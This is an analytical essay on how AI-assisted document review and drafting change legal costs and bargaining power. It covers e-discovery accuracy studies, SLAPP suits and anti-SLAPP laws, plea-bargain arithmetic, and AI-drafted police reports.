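The housekeeper in the wage dispute might hold some payslips and a few hundred text messages. If she had worked for a national cleaning chain, the chain could hold millions of emails, rotas and payroll records. She could ask for them in a one-page request, and the chain would have to pay lawyers to look through them. The chain could impose little expense on her with a similar request, because she has so few documents to search.

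The Supreme Court confirmed in 1978 that the side holding the documents normally pays to answer requests for them, but a judge can make the asking side pay if the burden is excessive, as IAALS's *Allocating the Costs of Discovery* explains. In one case it cites, a party estimated that answering a single request could cost up to $9.75 million.

The best-known figures come from a 2012 study by RAND, an American research institute, for which eight very large companies supplied data on 57 cases. For every dollar the companies spent on producing electronic documents, about 73 cents went on review, in which lawyers decide what is relevant and what they may withhold. Collecting the documents took 8 cents and processing them took 19.

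Reveal, which sells review software, cites a RAND estimate of $18,000 per gigabyte and puts the average cost at about $2.3 million a case. That average comes from cases that giant companies picked themselves, so it doesn't represent ordinary lawsuits. Studies have also found tenfold to hundredfold differences in the cost per document or per gigabyte, according to a guide from GW Law.

Human review was expensive and not very consistent. In one experiment that RAND describes, seven teams of lawyers with the same training and instructions judged the same 12,000 groups of documents. One team marked 23 per cent of the groups as relevant and another marked 54 per cent.

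### How technology-assisted review works

Suppose the cleaning chain has 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are relevant to the request. At 50 documents an hour, people would need 20,000 hours to read them all. Technology-assisted review replaces most of that reading with five steps:

1. **Sample.** The chain's lawyers pick a few thousand documents. A random sample of 2,000 would contain only about 20 relevant ones, so they may add others that they find by keyword.
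2. **Label.** A lawyer marks each document in the sample as relevant or not.
3. **Train.** The software works out which words and other features distinguish the two groups.
4. **Rank.** It scores all the other documents, and the lawyers read those with the highest scores. In continuous active learning, a newer version of the method, the software uses each of their decisions to update the ranking.
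5. **Check.** When few relevant documents are still turning up, the lawyers stop. They read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many they have missed.

Researchers judge the result by recall and precision, as defined in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011). Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review finds, and precision is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide because a program that rejected every document in this collection would be right 99 per cent of the time.

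The lawyers can usually raise recall by going further down the ranking, but precision then falls:

| Documents selected | Relevant ones among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 7,000 | 70% | 78% |
| 16,000 | 8,000 | 80% | 50% |
| 45,000 | 9,500 | 95% | 21% |

Going from the second row to the third means reading another 29,000 documents to find 1,500 more relevant ones. If a contract lawyer charges $1 per document, each additional relevant document costs about $19 to find. Whether that is worth paying depends on the case.

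### Did software beat human reviewers?

Grossman and Cormack used data from a 2009 competition run by a US government agency, in which teams searched 836,165 documents for material on set topics. They compared the results of two teams that used software with those of law students and professional reviewers who had judged samples of the same documents. A senior lawyer settled disputes over individual documents.

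Over five topics, the software teams had an average recall of 76.7 per cent, against 59.3 per cent for the human reviewers. Their average precision was 84.7 per cent against 31.7 per cent, a difference too large to be chance, though the difference in recall could have been. For an average topic, one of the two teams, from the University of Waterloo, read fewer than 2 per cent of the documents and needed about 30 hours.

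Some of the human errors were careless. One professional reviewer looking for evidence of document destruction rejected an email whose author wrote that he would be shredding until 11am.

Cormack helped to run the Waterloo team. The paper also compares human reviewers with two teams that did well, so it doesn't show that software in general would do better than people. But it undermined the assumption that having a person read everything is the safest method. In 2012 a federal judge approved technology-assisted review for the first time, and it later became routine in large cases.

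### Are language models better still?

A language model can skip the training step. A lawyer writes instructions describing what is relevant, and the model reads each document and marks it as relevant or not, with reasons.

The Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026) includes a test by Robert Keeling and three other lawyers at Redgrave, a discovery law firm. They ran a commercial tool, Relativity's aiR for Review, on 1,600 documents from a closed investigation. It found 83.9 per cent of the relevant documents (recall), and 84.7 per cent of the documents it selected were relevant (precision). Including documents the tool called borderline raised recall to 96.2 per cent but lowered precision to 58.4 per cent. The tool did badly when relevance depended on a document's date, a ticked box or the layout of a spreadsheet. The tool used a model from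 May 2024, so current ones may do better.

About a third of those 1,600 documents were relevant, which inflates the precision figure. The tool wrongly selected 85 of the 1,041 irrelevant documents, or about 8 per cent. At that rate it would select 81,000 irrelevant documents from the cleaning chain's million, along with about 8,400 relevant ones, so precision would be 9 per cent. Actual precision would probably be somewhat higher, since much of what a company keeps is obviously irrelevant.

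Redgrave then tested the tool against a conventional review of 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. Keeling's *Results Are In* reports that one lawyer spent about 18 hours on the AI review, while a team of 24 using older machine-learning software spent 1,123 hours. An expert who didn't know either result judged a random sample of 1,000 documents. By his judgement, the AI review had found 88 per cent of the relevant documents and the team 64 per cent. However, only 29 per cent of the documents the AI review marked as relevant were relevant, compared with 39 per cent for the team.

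*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) argues that this comparison is unfair. The team's 64 per cent includes only documents that the software found and a junior lawyer then approved, while the AI's 88 per cent includes everything it selected. If both figures include only documents that a junior lawyer approved, the AI's recall drops to 59.5 per cent. Cormack and Grossman also ran an older type of software that learned from only 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions, and it did about as well as the language model. Converting the documents into numbers took less than an hour, and the older software then needed eight seconds on an ordinary computer.

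They helped develop that older method, so they have a stake in the answer too, and everyone is arguing about a single set of documents. But their objection is sound, and it matters for costs. Vanderbilt Law School's *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field* describes a talk Keeling gave at an earlier firm, in which he put the price of review at just over $1 a document for people and 15 cents for a language model. The table combines those prices with 18 hours of a lawyer's time at Arbel's average rate of $292 an hour.

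| Who or what reads | 45,004 documents | 1,000,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| People read everything | $45,000 | $1,000,000 |
| A language model reads everything | $12,000 | $155,000 |
| People label 2,000, older software does the rest | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The last row leaves out the specialist who runs the software and assumes that 2,000 labels are enough for the larger collection. The real price of the language model is also uncertain, because Relativity refused to tell Cormack and Grossman what it charges customers who exceed their allowance.

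The two methods also work together. HaystackID's *Leveraging Hybrid Generative AI + Technology-Assisted Review Workflows to Reduce Review Populations* describes a case in which the company ranked 748,612 documents with older software and sent only the top 54,380 to a language model. At 15 cents a document, using the model would cost about $8,000 instead of $112,000.

Before handing anything over, the holder must also remove privileged documents, such as confidential advice from its lawyers. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) reports a saving of 75 per cent on this job in one matter, but warns that per-document fees could make the tool poor value for very large collections.

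### Who keeps the saving?

Expensive discovery gives the accuser bargaining power. Suppose a former employee's claim against the cleaning chain is worth $500,000 on average at trial, and going to trial would cost her $100,000. If the chain must spend $1 million on document review to fight the claim, it will settle for anything up to $1.5 million, and she will accept anything above $400,000. If they settle halfway, she gets $950,000. If review costs only $200,000, the chain will pay no more than $700,000, and the halfway settlement falls to $550,000. She gets $400,000 less, although her claim is as strong as before.

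By the same arithmetic, cheaper document search makes nuisance suits less profitable. At the old prices, a plaintiff with a claim worth only $50,000 could have demanded up to $1.05 million.

The lawyer Gail Gottehrer agrees in *Discovery disrupted* (Financier Worldwide, 2026) that the cost of discovery often pushes companies to settle cases they might win, but she doubts that AI will lead to many more trials, because companies also fear juries and bad publicity. Only 0.6 per cent of the federal civil cases that ended in 2025 did so during or after a trial.

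The side that holds the documents may not get the whole saving either. In a 2025 survey cited in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy, 52 per cent of American in-house lawyers said they already used generative AI, but companies hadn't yet seen lower bills from their outside law firms.

Judges can give part of the saving to the accuser through the proportionality rule, which lets a party demand only documents whose likely value justifies the expense, given what is at stake and what each side can afford. If review costs a fifth as much, a judge could let the former employee ask for five times as many documents. The chain would still spend $1 million, so she would keep her bargaining power and see far more evidence. If the judge keeps the request as it was, the chain keeps the saving. The Engstroms think the second response would shift settlements substantially towards companies, though the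 shift would be hard to see in any one case. There seems to be no count of which response judges choose more often.

AI helps the accuser more directly once the documents arrive. A company can hide a few damaging emails by handing over a huge number of documents. Curl and colleagues mention lawyers who printed documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make them hard to read. Suppose the chain hands over 200,000 documents. Paying people to read them at $1 each would cost $200,000, which no small law firm would spend on a $150,000 claim that earns it a $50,000 fee. A language model could read them all for $30,000, or for $3,000 if older software ranked them first and the model read only the top 20,000. The chain could then no longer rely on volume to hide evidence from a firm that knows how to use these tools.

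Some accusers already use AI to review what the other side hands over. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, which Gottehrer describes, the accuser's expert used AI to pick out useful documents from those Shell had produced. A magistrate judge ordered the accuser to disclose the expert's instructions to the AI, but the district court has put that order on hold. In *White v. Walmart*, a lawyer asked an AI program which of Walmart's answers were inadequate and sent its list to Walmart and the court. The judge criticised him for not checking it.

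The side that holds the documents still has a head start, because it can search them before the accuser requests any. Trey Cox, who defends large companies, argues in Bloomberg Government's *AI Hones Bet-the-Company Cases Early, Scaling Back Discovery Woes* (2026) that a company's chief lawyer can now understand the central issues in a dispute within 30 days. A company that finds a damaging email in the first month can offer a settlement before the accuser knows the email exists.

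Cheaper search helps the side that holds the documents more when the request stays the same and the production is small, but it helps the accuser more when the evidence is buried in a production so large that her lawyers could never have read it all.

### How to hand over less

The side that holds the documents also runs the search, so it has several ways to find fewer relevant documents. The simplest is to stop early. Courts and lawyers commonly accept a search that finds 70 to 75 per cent of the relevant documents, so the cleaning chain could stop at the first row of the earlier table and leave out 3,000 relevant documents.

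The chain could also mislabel the sample. Suppose managers used the word "rounding" when they cut hours from timesheets, and the chain's lawyers mark those emails as irrelevant. The software will then give every similar email a low score. The Engstroms point out that one decision can hide a whole category of documents, and that a small team can keep that decision secret more easily than the many lawyers who used to read everything.

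One sentence in a language model's instructions could do the same. In the first test, Keeling's team told the tool that certain industry terms didn't by themselves make a document relevant. The team had a good reason, because the tool was selecting too many documents, but a dishonest lawyer could use a similar sentence to exclude relevant evidence.

If the chain had to disclose its labels or instructions, the accuser could see how it treated the "rounding" emails. But the labelled sample includes private documents that have nothing to do with the case, and the chain can argue that its choices reveal its lawyers' strategy, which the law protects. With continuous active learning, the labels also keep changing, so there is no single sample to inspect.

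Disclosing the recall estimate is less intrusive, but it would reveal only that the search stopped too early. If the same lawyers label the documents in the final check, they will repeat any mistakes or deliberate mislabelling. Redgrave's opioid study shows how large the error can be without any dishonesty. Cameron stresses in *Gen AI TAR* that the human team's own check reported finding 100 per cent of the relevant documents, while the independent expert's sample put the figure at 64 per cent.

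A small check is also imprecise. In the second row of the table, the chain has left out 2,000 relevant documents among 984,000. A random sample of 1,500 would contain about three of them. If the lawyers found three, they could conclude only that they had missed between 400 and 5,800, so recall could be from 58 to 95 per cent.

The best protection is probably review by an expert who doesn't know what the software or the first reviewers decided. Grossman (2024) argues that an estimate of recall is valid only if it rests on independent assessments, which are rare in lawsuits. Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022), in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, also call for better measures of quality, and have collected search protocols from real cases as examples.

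American judges usually let the side that holds the documents choose its own search method, as long as the process is reasonable. One good reason, raised by the Engstroms, is that long arguments about software could use up the savings and drive companies back to older methods, which are no more honest. The law is less settled for language models. In January 2026, Winston & Strawn could find no ruling that it is reasonable to let a language model decide which documents are relevant (*Guardrails Before Greenlights*).

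### Did digitisation fail to make discovery cheaper?

Curl and colleagues' warning about an arms race relies on the history of digitisation. They think lawyers used the surge in documents to drive up each other's costs, but none of the three figures they cite is strong enough evidence for that claim.

Discovery makes up an estimated third to a half of litigation costs in cases that use it. The Engstroms date this estimate to 2000, before most of the change in document search. It is also a share, so it can't show whether total costs rose or fell.

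The second comes from Fortune 200 companies, whose average spending on large cases rose 74 per cent, from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, while consumer prices rose by about a quarter. The figure covers all litigation costs, not only discovery, and may have risen because the companies faced more or bigger cases. The data also end four years before the first judge approved technology-assisted review. None of the eight companies in RAND's study used such software for review at the time.

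The third is an estimate that parties hand over more than 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial. It comes from a trade association of defence lawyers, who want narrower discovery, and there is no comparable figure from when documents were kept on paper.

Newer data doesn't show whether spending on review has fallen, because the figures are shares of total discovery spending. Gottehrer reports that review fell from 73 per cent of that spending in RAND's study to 64 per cent in a 2024 study, and that the industry expects 52 per cent in 2029. Suppose a company used to spend $73 on review and $27 on everything else. At a 64 per cent share, review now costs $48 if the other costs are still $27, but $96 if they have doubled to $54.

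The older figures show that large cases were still very expensive in 2008, but we can't tell what they would have cost if people had read all the emails on paper.

Digitisation also differs from AI because email made it cheaper to create and keep documents as well as to search them, so the number of documents grew while the tools improved. AI might do this too, since companies now store chatbot conversations and data from AI agents, and Gottehrer thinks the new material could cancel the savings. But at Keeling's prices, a company would need almost seven times as many documents before review by a language model cost as much as review by people used to.

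## Does cheap defence weaken lawsuits meant to silence critics?

Cheap defence should matter most when the accuser sues to make the accused spend money. In a strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, the accuser uses the burden of defending a suit to silence or punish criticism. Unlike someone who brings a nuisance suit to get a settlement, the accuser in a SLAPP wants an article taken down and may be content to lose money on the case. AI can help a critic answer a threat and get a hopeless claim dismissed early, but it helps much less if the case goes to trial.

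### How a suit can silence someone without winning

Suppose a blogger writes that a property developer bribed a councillor. The developer's lawyer sends her a letter demanding that she delete the article, apologise and pay damages. Such letters often also forbid the recipient to discuss them. Many disputes end with the letter. According to SafeJournalists' *2025 Report*, which summarises the latest count by the Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe (CASE), threat letters silence more people than lawsuits do.

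If the blogger refuses, the developer can sue her for defamation and add claims under privacy, data protection or copyright law, and she must answer each one separately. He can also sue her editor and publisher, or sue in another country, where she would need a second lawyer. CASE's *A 2024 Report on SLAPPs in Europe* (2024) describes a suit by a nephew of Greece's prime minister over reports about a surveillance scandal. He demanded €250,000 from each of seven journalists and media outlets, plus possible fines.

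In countries with broad discovery, such as the United States, the developer can then ask for years of emails, notes and drafts. Finally, he can drop the case before a judge rules. Under the American rule, each side usually pays its own lawyers, so the blogger still owes hers, and she may hesitate to write about him again.

### Who sues whom, and how do the cases end?

CASE documented 1,303 of these suits between 2010 and 2024. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *CASE Report 2025*, businesses and businesspeople brought 45.2 per cent of the 2023 cases, and politicians or public officials brought 35.5 per cent. Individual journalists are the most common targets. The accuser is therefore usually the stronger party, as in debt collection.

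Some targets face many suits at once. The Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia was facing 42 civil libel suits when she was murdered in 2017. The Croatian journalists' association counted at least 696 active suits against journalists and media outlets, with total claims of over €3.1 million. That is an average of only about €4,500 per suit, so the number of suits may be a bigger burden than the size of any one claim.

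CASE's counts don't show a surge since chatbots appeared. It first reported 161 new suits for 2022, then 166 for 2023 and 167 for 2024, while self-represented suits in American federal courts were rising quickly. But CASE relies on its members and on targets to report cases, and it has to infer the accuser's motive from the circumstances. It also counts only suits that reached a court, not threat letters, where cheap drafting should have the largest effect.

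CASE's 2024 report doesn't give figures on how the cases end. The best American figures come from a New York University database described in CJR's *The SLAPP Problem Is Worse Than We Thought* (2025). The database lists 500 alleged SLAPPs from 2024. Judges dismissed 49 per cent of them, and fully or partly dismissed 46 of the 69 suits against media organisations and authors.

These figures probably make fighting back look safer than it is. The database includes a case only if a judge cited an anti-SLAPP law, so it leaves out the twelve states without one. It also leaves out everyone who deleted an article after the first letter.

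### What a defence costs

In February 2025 Dan Neidle, a former head of tax at the law firm Clifford Chance, published a report on a tax avoidance scheme and Setu Kamal, a barrister connected with it. Kamal demanded that Neidle apologise and publicly state his "sincere belief" that Kamal was the country's leading tax barrister. He then sued for £8 million and represented himself at the hearing. In March 2026 the judge ended the claim before trial (Collins Rice, 2026, *Setu Kamal v Tax Policy Associates Ltd & Anor*). She also declared it a SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation), the first time an English court had done so under a 2023 law.

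In *We defeated an £8m libel claim*, Neidle (2026) puts his costs at £146,644 over six months, even with a smaller legal team than usual. Kamal had to pay the whole sum and did. Neidle still thinks the rational choice for someone without his money and training would have been to delete the report. He has an interest in this view because he is campaigning to change libel law, but the size of his costs supports it, since few bloggers could find £146,644 while they wait for a judge.

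The case is also an example of an accuser using AI. According to Particle.news' *High Court Throws Out £8m Libel Suit Against Dan Neidle*, the judge criticised Kamal for citing fake cases that AI had generated. Kamal, a tax barrister who wasn't a libel specialist, still forced Neidle into a six-figure defence, but English law made Kamal pay the bill.

American targets often can't count on that. Victoria Baranetsky, the chief lawyer at the Center for Investigative Reporting, told CJR that a years-long libel suit nearly bankrupted the organisation, even though it is in California, which has one of the strongest anti-SLAPP laws. A small Wisconsin newspaper also came close to bankruptcy after reporting that a businessman had used an anti-gay slur at a public meeting.

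Newsrooms can share this risk. *We can't have a lightning strike kill our business* (Granger, 2026) describes Reporters Shield, a mutual defence fund that charges an average of $3,500 a year. The European Correspondent, a news outlet, raised €7,000 from readers to pay for three years. A defence as expensive as Neidle's would cost roughly 50 times the average annual fee, so the fund depends on most members not being sued. It gives a small newsroom some of an insurer's advantage, because no single case can ruin the newsroom. If AI reduces the cost of each defence, the fund can charge less or cover more newsrooms.

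### What AI could not have made cheap for Greenpeace

The pipeline company Energy Transfer sued three Greenpeace organisations over protests against its Dakota Access Pipeline in 2016 and 2017. In March 2025 a North Dakota jury found that the organisations had incited illegal acts against the company and published false statements about it, and ordered them to pay about $667 million. Judge James Gion later cut the award to $345 million. On 2 November 2026 he refused a new trial, according to KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026).

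Greenpeace (2026) calls the suit a SLAPP and is appealing to the state's supreme court. Energy Transfer says the unanimous verdict confirms that Greenpeace is responsible for the harm. The verdict doesn't settle Energy Transfer's motive, because an accuser can sue to silence a critic and still win, but it shows why a target can't treat every such suit as a bluff.

If the defence cost $20 million and AI could have cut that by 90 per cent, Greenpeace would have saved $18 million, about 5 per cent of what it now owes. AI couldn't have replaced the dozens of witnesses or done much to shorten a trial that lasted more than three weeks. The protests began ten years ago, and the Greenpeace organisations still don't know whether they will have to pay.

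Written argument can still be worth a lot in a case this large. Gion's decision to cut the award saved Greenpeace about $322 million, and an appeal is mostly written work. But an organisation that owes $345 million will pay for the best lawyers it can find, so the price of drafting hardly matters to it.

### Which costs do anti-SLAPP laws remove?

Thirty-eight American states and the District of Columbia have anti-SLAPP laws, though their strength varies. North Dakota has none, and neither does the federal government. Under California's law, the accused can file a special motion soon after receiving the complaint. She must first show that the suit concerns protected speech or petitioning. The accuser must then show, with evidence, that he has a real chance of winning. Discovery normally stops while the judge decides, and if the accused wins the motion, she recovers her lawyers' fees.

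These protections can disappear in federal court, where judges disagree about how much of a state's law applies. In June 2026, for example, the Media Law Resource Center reported that a court had dismissed a defamation suit against the comedian John Oliver but refused to award fees under New York's law. TerraDaily quotes a warning that accusers who want to shut an organisation down will therefore try hard to sue in federal court.

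The European Union adopted Directive 2024/1069 in April 2024. It lets judges dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early and make an abusive accuser pay the target's costs. Judges can also require the accuser to deposit money for those costs in advance. The directive protects targets against abusive judgments from outside the EU as well (Eunews, 2026).

Member states had until 7 May 2026 to put these rules into national law. *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026) lists seven that had finished by then: Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden. In July the European Commission opened infringement proceedings against 14 of the 26 countries that the directive binds, including Germany, Italy and Spain (EAPIL, *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition*, 2026).

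The directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element. Just 8.5 per cent of the suits in CASE's database involve parties or courts in different countries. The directive's definition is broader, since a domestic suit can qualify if its subject matters in another country, but judges may interpret this narrowly. A German advice centre found a cross-border element in 11 of about 40 possible SLAPPs, so a law limited to such cases would leave out nearly three-quarters of the people the centre helped. Austria's draft law would also protect people in domestic cases. *Austria* (Komarova, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 press freedom groups were still asking for tougher penalties and cover for criminal cases before parliament votes on the draft.

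Greenpeace International is testing the European protections in a Dutch suit, where it accuses Energy Transfer of abusing the American courts. *Greenpeace's Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that the suit moved forward in June. But in August, Gion ordered the group to withdraw any argument that the North Dakota suit had no legal basis and barred it from seeking compensation that would offset the verdict. A target with property in both countries may therefore be unable to use the European protections fully.

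The United Kingdom's law applies to England and Wales and covers only speech about economic crime, such as fraud. In June 2026, Baroness Stowell, a member of the House of Lords, and John Whittingdale, a Member of Parliament, each introduced a bill that would go further, according to the International Bar Association's *Freedom of expression*. The UK Anti-SLAPP Coalition's *The first ‘statutory SLAPP’ only underscores the need for universal anti-SLAPP protections* (2026) argues that the Neidle case shows why people who write about other subjects need the same protection.

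The current English test is also demanding. The target must show that the accuser intended to cause harassment, expense or inconvenience beyond what a properly conducted case would cause. Collins Rice put some of Kamal's conduct down to his inexperience in libel law, but she found intent in his attempt to get an injunction without telling Neidle, the inflated £8 million figure, and his attempts to obtain confidential information about Neidle's journalism. Once a target proves intent, the accuser must show that he would probably win at trial. Kamal offered no valid evidence, but by then Neidle had already won on ordinary legal grounds.

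The table shows what each remedy can save a target.

| Remedy | Cost it can remove | Cost that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Early dismissal | Trial and most later legal work | Preparing the motion, and perhaps an appeal |
| Halt to discovery | Searching files and attending depositions while the judge decides | Full discovery if the case survives |
| Fee shifting | The legal bill, after the target wins | Finding the money first, and the target's own time |
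| Deposit for costs | The risk that the accuser can't pay that bill | The defence itself |
| Refusal to enforce a foreign judgment | Damages the accuser would collect at home | The defence abroad, and any property there |

All of these remedies depend on a judge, so they do little for a blogger who gives in to the first letter.

### What AI can do for each side

AI is most useful to the target when the threat letter arrives. Somebody who has never seen one may not know whether the sender has a case. Collins Rice thought Neidle's expertise might have made him sceptical of the £8 million demand, and a chatbot can help people without that expertise to be more sceptical too. Parts of Kamal's claim had basic faults that current models could probably identify. He sued partly over a phrase that he said appeared in search results, although English law requires a court to read an article as a whole.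 He also asked for an apology that no court can order.

A chatbot can also help the blogger check her evidence for each statement, correct any mistakes and draft a firm reply. If the developer sues anyway, the chatbot can help her prepare a motion for early dismissal. Accuracy matters more than speed here, because a blogger whose story is false needs to find out before she refuses to correct it.

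Some defences need information that isn't in the letter or the article. Kamal based his £8 million figure on a contract with a company that promoted a tax scheme. Neidle hadn't realised he could demand a copy, but his lawyers had, and they received it a few days before the hearing. The contract entitled Kamal to £50,000 and a small percentage of turnover, and the tax authority was already pursuing the company. AI could have suggested asking for the contract, but Neidle would still have had to wait for it.

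An accuser can use AI to find critics and send all of them letters threatening to sue. Suppose a company finds 1,000 hostile reviews and articles. If a lawyer spends two hours on each letter at Arbel's average rate of $292 an hour, the letters cost $584,000. If AI writes them and a lawyer spends five minutes checking each one, they cost about $24,000. If half the critics delete their pages, the cost per deleted page falls from about $1,170 to about $50.

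The company pays no filing fee for these letters, so sending them has no minimum cost, unlike filing a wave of lawsuits. Critics may take the letters less seriously once they know how cheap they are to write. But critics can't tell which of the 1,000 recipients the company would sue, and it can sue one or two to frighten the rest.

Takedown demands put even more pressure on critics, because the accuser sends the demand to the website that hosts the criticism. American copyright law protects a host from liability if it promptly removes the material, so the host has little reason to examine a doubtful complaint. The critic can object, and the host can then restore the page if the accuser doesn't sue. AI can write the objection in seconds, but the critic still has to give her name and address, which she may not dare to do if she is anonymous.

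AI therefore helps both sides at the letter stage, and the result depends on how many recipients use it. A company that sends letters in bulk has a strong reason to use AI, but a frightened blogger may delete the page before asking anyone for advice, just as many debtors never answer a complaint.

### When does the target gain?

Suppose the blogger values keeping her article online at £2,000. Defending it would cost £20,000 with a lawyer, or £500 if she does it herself with AI. If she loses, she will owe £100,000 in damages and the other side's costs. The table shows her average cost of fighting if each side pays its own legal costs when she wins.

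| Her chance of losing | With a lawyer | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | £25,000 | £5,500 |
| 1 per cent | £21,000 | £1,500 |

She should fight only in the last case, where the defence is cheap and the risk is small. AI reduces the cost of the defence in every row, but a 5 per cent risk of losing £100,000 is still enough to make her delete the article. An early dismissal rule can reduce that risk by ending a weak claim before the accuser can wear her down or take her to trial.

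Full fee shifting can have much the same effect as AI. If a blogger has a 1 per cent chance of losing and recovers her lawyer's whole fee when she wins, fighting with a lawyer costs her £1,200 on average. But she has to find the £20,000 fee first, so AI is more useful than fee shifting to a blogger without savings.

The calculation also assumes that she is no more likely to lose without a lawyer. That is plausible if the article is true, she has the documents to prove it, and the judge can decide the case from written filings. It is much less plausible if the case depends on the memory of a nervous source, or if the accuser can put her through months of depositions, because AI doesn't do most of the work she faces in those cases.

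Many targets can't defend themselves in court without a lawyer. American courts generally require companies and non-profit organisations to have one, so a small newspaper that is a company can't represent itself the way a blogger can. AI would remove only part of the newspaper's legal bill. If it cut the cost of a £146,644 defence by a third, the most that it usually saved law students in the trials described earlier, the newspaper would still owe about £98,000.

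Other defendants could go to prison. Criminal cases make up 21.7 per cent of the suits that CASE recorded up to 2023, mostly because many European countries still treat defamation as a crime. In Italy, the sentence can be up to three years. A journalist might reasonably risk £500 and a few evenings on a civil claim that a judge can dismiss early, but she would be unwise to rely on a chatbot when she could be jailed.

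## Do prosecutors or criminal defendants gain more?

The economics of civil suits applies only partly to prosecutors. They pay no filing fee and win no money, so they don't decide whether to bring a case by comparing legal fees with a likely award. Their main limit is staff. American prosecutors' offices had only 5.1 per cent more staff in 2020 than in 2005 (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026, *Hiding in Plain Sight*). Prosecutors can't try everyone they charge, so they need most defendants to plead guilty, usually in return for a lighter charge or sentence.

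Public defenders, the lawyers whom the state pays to represent people who can't afford one, are short of time too. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, cite caseloads of up to 525 minor cases per lawyer in Utah and 1,000 clients in Louisiana. A lawyer with 1,000 clients who works 2,000 hours a year has two hours for each, including time in court.

### How AI could change a plea bargain

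Suppose a prosecutor's office has 2,500 hours a year for trials and each trial takes 100 hours, so it can try 25 people. If 100 people refuse its plea offers, each has a one-in-four chance of a trial, and the office drops the other 75 cases. A trial ends in conviction 60 per cent of the time, with a sentence of 60 months. An accused person who refuses an offer therefore faces an average of nine months in prison (0.25 × 0.6 × 60), and someone who cares only about the average would reject any longer offer.

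If AI halves the work of preparing a trial, the office can try 50 people. A defendant who refuses a plea deal now faces 18 months on average, so the office can demand plea sentences twice as long with the same evidence. That average can rise further even if the office can't hold any more trials. If the prospect of 18 months leads 50 of the 100 defendants to plead guilty, the office can try everyone who is left, and anyone who refuses then faces 36 months.

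The defence gains by finding evidence it would otherwise miss. Suppose each of the 100 cases comes with ten hours of recordings, and the public defenders have 200 hours to watch them, enough for 20 cases. In one case out of five, the recordings show an illegal search, which cuts the chance of conviction from 60 to 10 per cent if the defenders find it. They find four of the illegal searches and miss 16. If AI transcripts let them check a case in two hours, they can check all 100 cases and find all 20 searches.

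The table shows the longest plea that the 100 people would accept, on average.

| | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosecutors without AI** | 8.7 months | 7.5 months |
| **Prosecutors with AI** | 17.4 months | 15.0 months |

If both sides use AI, the 16 people whose defenders would have missed the illegal search do much better, because they can now refuse any offer above three months. The 80 people with no such evidence do worse. In this example, the accused gain as a group only if more than two-thirds of the recordings contain evidence that useful.

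The result depends heavily on the assumption that prosecutors' hours limit the number of trials. If the court has judges and courtrooms for only 25 trials a year, prosecutors can't threaten more trials than that, even if they are better prepared. The top row then applies whatever the prosecutors buy, and only the defenders' software makes a difference.

The model also leaves out the time people spend in jail before trial. Cozier (2026), in *The Sixth Amendment in the Age of Data*, describes Rayshod Ashton, who spent four months in a Missouri jail because his public defender had too many cases to take his to trial for another six months. A defendant in that position who is offered a three-month sentence has a reason to plead guilty even if he is sure to win at trial. If AI helped his lawyer prepare sooner, the offer would be easier to refuse, as long as the court also had an earlier date free.

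### Penalties that assume trials are scarce

Cheaper prosecution could also make sentences longer than lawmakers wanted. Abramowicz cites research arguing that American legislatures often set criminal penalties higher than they think necessary, to give prosecutors something to bargain with. Suppose legislators think two years is right for an offence but set the penalty at five, expecting most defendants to plead guilty in exchange for two. A prosecutor with little time for trials will offer two years, but one who can easily prepare for trial has less reason to and may hold out for four.

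Judges could prevent this where they have discretion over the sentence, but not where the law sets a mandatory minimum. Abramowicz hopes judges will adjust if people talk openly about falling legal costs.

Not every prosecutor would ask for a longer sentence. Abramowicz notes that some told a researcher in the 1960s they bargained partly to avoid penalties they considered unrealistic. Such prosecutors would presumably keep offering two years even if trials took no time or money. Nobody has settled whether plea offers are mostly discounts from a fair sentence or sentences after trial are mostly penalties for refusing a plea. The danger is much greater if trial sentences are penalties.

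Cheaper trials would also help some defendants. R Street Institute's *Due Processing* argues that AI could help reverse the long decline in trials, and more defendants would then have the evidence against them tested.

### AI-written police reports

A criminal case usually starts with a police report, which may be the only official account of what happened. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* points out that the report influences whether a judge keeps the accused in jail, whether the defence can exclude evidence, and what plea the prosecutor offers.

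Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that writes police reports. It transcribes the camera's audio and sends the transcript to an OpenAI language model, along with the type of crime and whether the officer made an arrest. The model writes a narrative with gaps for the officer to fill in. The officer then has to edit it and confirm that it is accurate.

Axon advertised Draft One with a police department's report that it cut writing time by 82 per cent. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim in Manchester, New Hampshire, by randomly assigning 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual. The department's records system timed 755 reports from opening to submission, and Draft One made no significant difference to how long they took.

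The headline estimate is not very informative because a few reports stayed open for a very long time. The result is clearer for the 732 reports that officers finished within four hours, which took about 51 minutes without AI and two minutes longer with it. The margin of error includes a saving of about six minutes, but not the 41 minutes that Axon's figure implies.

According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, Adams, a former officer, had expected the program to save time, but he distrusted the 82 per cent figure because it came from officers' own estimates. The result could be explained by many officers already using templates, and by Draft One not filling in the separate entries for each witness and piece of property, which make up much of a report.

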